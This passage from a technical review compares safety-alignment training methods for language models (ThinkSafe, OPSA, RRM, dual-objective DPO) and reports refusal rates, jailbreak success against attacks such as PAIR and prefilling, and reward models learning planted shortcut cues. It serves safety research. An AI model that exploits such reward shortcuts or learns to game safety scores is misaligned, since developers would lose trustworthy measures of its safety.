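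Training on outside answers sometimes improved safety more than training on the model's own. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, STAR-1 lowered the score to 13.6 and ThinkSafe to 19.1, though the STAR-1 model refused 12.0% of harmless requests instead of 1.6% and reasoned less well. Lee and colleagues also trained two models of similar size on each other's answers, which were generated in the same way. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B improved by 14.3 points on safety with answers from Qwen3-1.7B and by 8.0 with its own. Reasoning scores fell for both models after the swap, by 22.6 points for Qwen3-1.7B.

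Using the model's own answers is also not enough. In another run, the team left out the instruction, sampled five answers to each prompt, and kept the prompt only if all five were safe. Qwen3-8B's score worsened slightly, to 21.3. A prompt that the model answers safely 90% of the time has a 59% chance of passing this filter, compared with 3% for a prompt it answers safely half the time. The training set therefore consisted mostly of requests the model already refused.

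Any blind spot in Llama Guard 3 would bias all these safety scores in favor of ThinkSafe, because the classifier both selected ThinkSafe's training answers and scored the answers on the three harmfulness tests.

Lee and colleagues offer a mathematical reason why a model's own answers disturb it less. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that the model's answer to a prompt passes the safety filter, and $p^{+}$ the model's distribution over its passing answers. For any distribution $r$ over passing answers,

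$$\mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p_{\text{ref}}) = -\log \alpha + \mathrm{KL}(r \,\|\, p^{+})$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before training and KL divergence measures how far one distribution is from another. The first term is the unavoidable price of answering safely, which is 4.6 nats if only 1% of answers pass. The second is zero only if the training answers follow the model's own distribution. An outside author adds to it, and so does the refusal instruction, to a degree that depends on how much it changes the mix of safe answers. The result concerns how far the model has to move, not how safe it becomes, which suits the finding that outside wording mostly harms reasoning.

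### Fresh answers during training

*Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of using self-generated answers. ThinkSafe's answers are fixed before training begins. In the new method, OPSA, the model writes new answers throughout training, while a frozen copy reads the same text with a safety instruction in front. Training moves the model's probabilities for each token toward those of the frozen copy.

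Across five models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, OPSA beat the team's reproduction of ThinkSafe by an average of 4.0 points on safety and 3.0 on reasoning. Fresh answers may not explain the whole gain, because OPSA had two other advantages that ThinkSafe lacked. The team picked the safety instruction from 30 candidates by measuring how often each one turned an unsafe answer into a safe one, and gave the frozen copy a second instruction to be helpful with harmless requests.

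The gains were also uneven. For Qwen3-1.7B, the average rate of harmful answers fell from 13.8% with ThinkSafe to 3.9% with OPSA, but needless refusals rose from 4.6% to 11.9%. On four kinds of jailbreak, OPSA had the lower average attack success rate in 13 of 20 comparisons. It did worse on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt based on the model's replies.

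On-policy training can also fail by making a model's answers short and overcautious. In *Constitutional On-Policy Safety Distillation*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the frozen copy a list of safety principles. On Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads both images and text, this raised the score on one safety benchmark from 68.6 to 99.5. But a judge rated the trained model's answers more helpful than the original's only 25% of the time.

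The team then trained the frozen copy before using it as a teacher. The training data combined the model's own answers with safe answers from stronger models, which the model had reworded. The final model beat the original in 78% of comparisons on safety and 81% on helpfulness. Without the model's own answers in the mixture, safety stayed about the same, but the score on MathVista, a test of visual mathematics, fell from 72.7 to 64.6. Content from stronger models was useful here, and familiar wording again protected other abilities more than safety.

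### The first few words

To find where in an answer safety is decided, Fu and colleagues also compared Qwen3-0.6B's token probabilities with and without a safety instruction on 500 harmful requests. The difference was largest in the first 10 tokens and faded after about 30.

This suggests another way for the DPO loss to fall while the model stays unsafe, because DPO adds up changes over the whole answer. In the earlier example, where the margin is 5 and each token shifts by 0.125 nats, the first ten tokens of the refusal become only 3.5 times more likely and those of the compliant answer 3.5 times less likely. A model that refused 1% of the time before training would now refuse about 11%, even though the loss has fallen to 0.007.

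An author's habits appear throughout an answer, so training can increase the margin at many tokens after the opening. Training could therefore teach the model a shortcut while changing the opening little. This argument assumes that a measurement made for distillation also holds for DPO, and confirming it would require measuring the margin token by token in a DPO run.

### Adding pairs in which the cue loses

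A more direct way to counter shortcuts is to add comparisons in which the cue predicts the wrong label. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) did this in *RRM* for a separate reward model built on Gemma-2-9B. They targeted cues that predict the label regardless of the prompt, such as length, bold text or a stock opening.

One method keeps the original pairs and their labels, and adds new pairs that include answers borrowed from other prompts. If only one answer in a new pair belongs to the prompt, it is labeled the winner. If neither does, the pair is labeled a tie. Suppose chosen answers tend to use bold text. For a prompt about repairing a bicycle, a plain answer that lost its original comparison now beats a bold answer about tax law, so bold text becomes a less reliable sign of the winning answer.

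The method would weaken the source cue in fixed-source pairs without removing it. Each prompt gets four borrowed answers, two from each source, which produce 14 extra comparisons. Leaving out ties, five comparisons per prompt are between an answer from source A and one from source B. If A supplied every chosen answer in the original data, it wins three of the five, so the source predicts 60% of these labels instead of 100%. But A still wins every comparison in which both answers address the prompt. A model could fit all the labels by preferring the relevant answer and, when both are relevant, the one from source A.

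The new reward model's accuracy rose from 78.5% to 83.9% on the safety part of RewardBench and from 51.5% to 65.6% on hard chat pairs, but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Some of the gain may come from extra training, since the method expanded the data from 700,000 examples to 2.4 million.

A test with a planted cue gives better evidence about the cause. Liu and colleagues added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the chosen answers, then trained an ordinary reward model and one that also used borrowed answers. Each model then picked the best of several answers to new prompts, some of which began with the phrase. The ordinary model favored answers with the phrase, and the model trained with borrowed answers favored them less. Because the researchers planted the cue themselves, the result shows that a reward model can learn an irrelevant cue from its training pairs and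 that extra comparisons can reduce the cue's effect.

The method is risky for safety data. It assumes that a rejected answer is still acceptable for its own prompt, because a language model usually wrote it for that prompt. If a prompt asks how to make a weapon, the method would therefore rank a rejected answer that gives instructions above a harmless answer borrowed from a prompt about gardening. It would also rank the instructions above a borrowed "I can't help with that", even though that is a good reply to almost any harmful request.

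If every prompt is harmful, every chosen answer refuses, and every rejected answer complies, then the counts are the same as for the two sources. The compliant answer is preferred in two of every five comparisons with a refusal. The improvement on RewardBench doesn't rule out this problem, because the one dedicated safety dataset supplied only about 4% of the original pairs. A developer could avoid the problem by never marking a compliant answer to a harmful request as preferred, and by treating a general refusal as relevant to any harmful request.

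Ye and colleagues' method for rectifying shortcuts changes the reward model instead of adding pairs. It treats features such as length or tone as ones that shouldn't affect the reward, and trains the model with a measure of similarity between answers that is insensitive to changes in them. Ye and colleagues report better accuracy on unfamiliar tasks and less reliance on shortcuts in the language models trained with the resulting rewards. The developer still has to decide which changes shouldn't affect the reward, which is hard when the cue is an author's overall writing style. Like DynaCF, the method applies to separate reward models, so its success supports the shortcut explanation for DPO only indirectly.

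### Training refusal directly

*Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) argues that the DPO loss is poorly suited to learning refusals. Lowering the probability of the harmful answer can widen the margin so much that learning nearly stops while the refusal is still unlikely.

The method splits the loss into two parts. One trains the model to refuse, even when a harmful answer has already begun. The other lowers the probability of harmful answers. Zhao and colleagues report that the trained models better resist a wide range of jailbreaks, including attacks that start the model's response with the first words of a harmful answer.

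The refusal part of the loss works like supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so it is low only if the model has become likely to produce the refusal. Recognizing who wrote the refusal doesn't lower it.

However, success with this loss doesn't identify a single cause, because the loss would help both if a shortcut had used up the training signal and if DPO had lowered the probability of both answers. The method also trains on partly harmful answers, which ordinary DPO data lacks, so the data may explain some of the improvement. Filtering pairs by CHES score raised refusal rates with plain DPO, so changing the loss isn't always necessary.

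### What single-source pairs cost

Single-source pairs remove the source cue, but they need a model that sometimes answers safely and sometimes doesn't. If a model refuses a harmful request with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ sampled answers include at least one refusal and one compliant answer is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$. With five samples, this is 94% when $p$ is 0.5 but only 5% when $p$ is 0.01 or 0.99. A model that almost always complies produces few safe answers to choose, and one that almost always refuses produces mostly pairs of two refusals.

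Instructing a model to refuse can produce the missing safe answers, as it did for ThinkSafe. Lee and colleagues caution that this relies on safety knowledge from earlier training, which a base model may lack. If preference pairs use the instruction only for the chosen answers, those answers could also contain cues that reveal their label.

The labels also reflect the judge's own preferences. Liu and colleagues had Gemma-2-9B write five answers to each prompt and ran DPO on the best and worst, once as scored by the ordinary reward model and once as scored by their improved one. Both datasets used the same prompts, and all the answers came from Gemma-2-9B. The model trained on the ordinary labels wrote answers averaging 2,416 characters, compared with 1,723 for the other, so using a single model to write the answers had not kept a preference for length out of the data.

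Choosing the judge by its benchmark score may not solve this. A study by He and colleagues compared a specialized reward model that scored 94.3 on RewardBench with an ordinary Llama chat model that scored 84.0. After DPO, the chat model's labels led to results that were 1.4 points better on average.

A developer also has to generate the answers again for every new model, whereas a pooled dataset can be reused for many. This takes little time for a small model. For Qwen3-0.6B, ThinkSafe needed 0.45 hours of generation and 2.6 hours of training, while reinforcement learning took 21.3 hours and produced a less safe model.

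### The missing experiment

None of these remedies varies the source of an answer separately from its safety in DPO pairs. A developer could do this by having two sources each write a refusal and a compliant answer to the same harmful requests, then marking the refusal as preferred in every pair. The developer could then build three datasets from the same answers.

| Who writes the refusal | Who writes the compliant answer | How often the source predicts the label |
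|---|---|---|
| Source A | Source B | 100% |
| A in half of the pairs, B in the rest | The other source | 50% |
| A in half of the pairs, B in the rest | The same source | 50% |

Each dataset should also come in two versions, one in which the rejected answers comply fully and one in which they give only partial help. This varies the size of the safety difference while keeping the source and the rule the same.

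If the model relies on the source shortcut, the first dataset should give a higher attack success rate than the second, especially when the safety difference is small. If wording differences reduce safety even when the source is uninformative, the second dataset should give a higher attack success rate than the third. Refusals never appear as rejected responses, so the DPO loss does not directly push down the probability of the model's own refusals. Using the trained model as one of the two sources and running the first dataset in both directions would show whether the asymmetry in *AIR* also appears in safety.

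He et al. already used much of this design to study general quality. A safety version would need compliant answers from both sources, though a well-trained model may decline to write them. It would also need more than the usual 100 test requests. With 500, the margin of error on an attack success rate near 50% is about 4 percentage points. Several training runs per dataset would show how much of any difference is due to chance.
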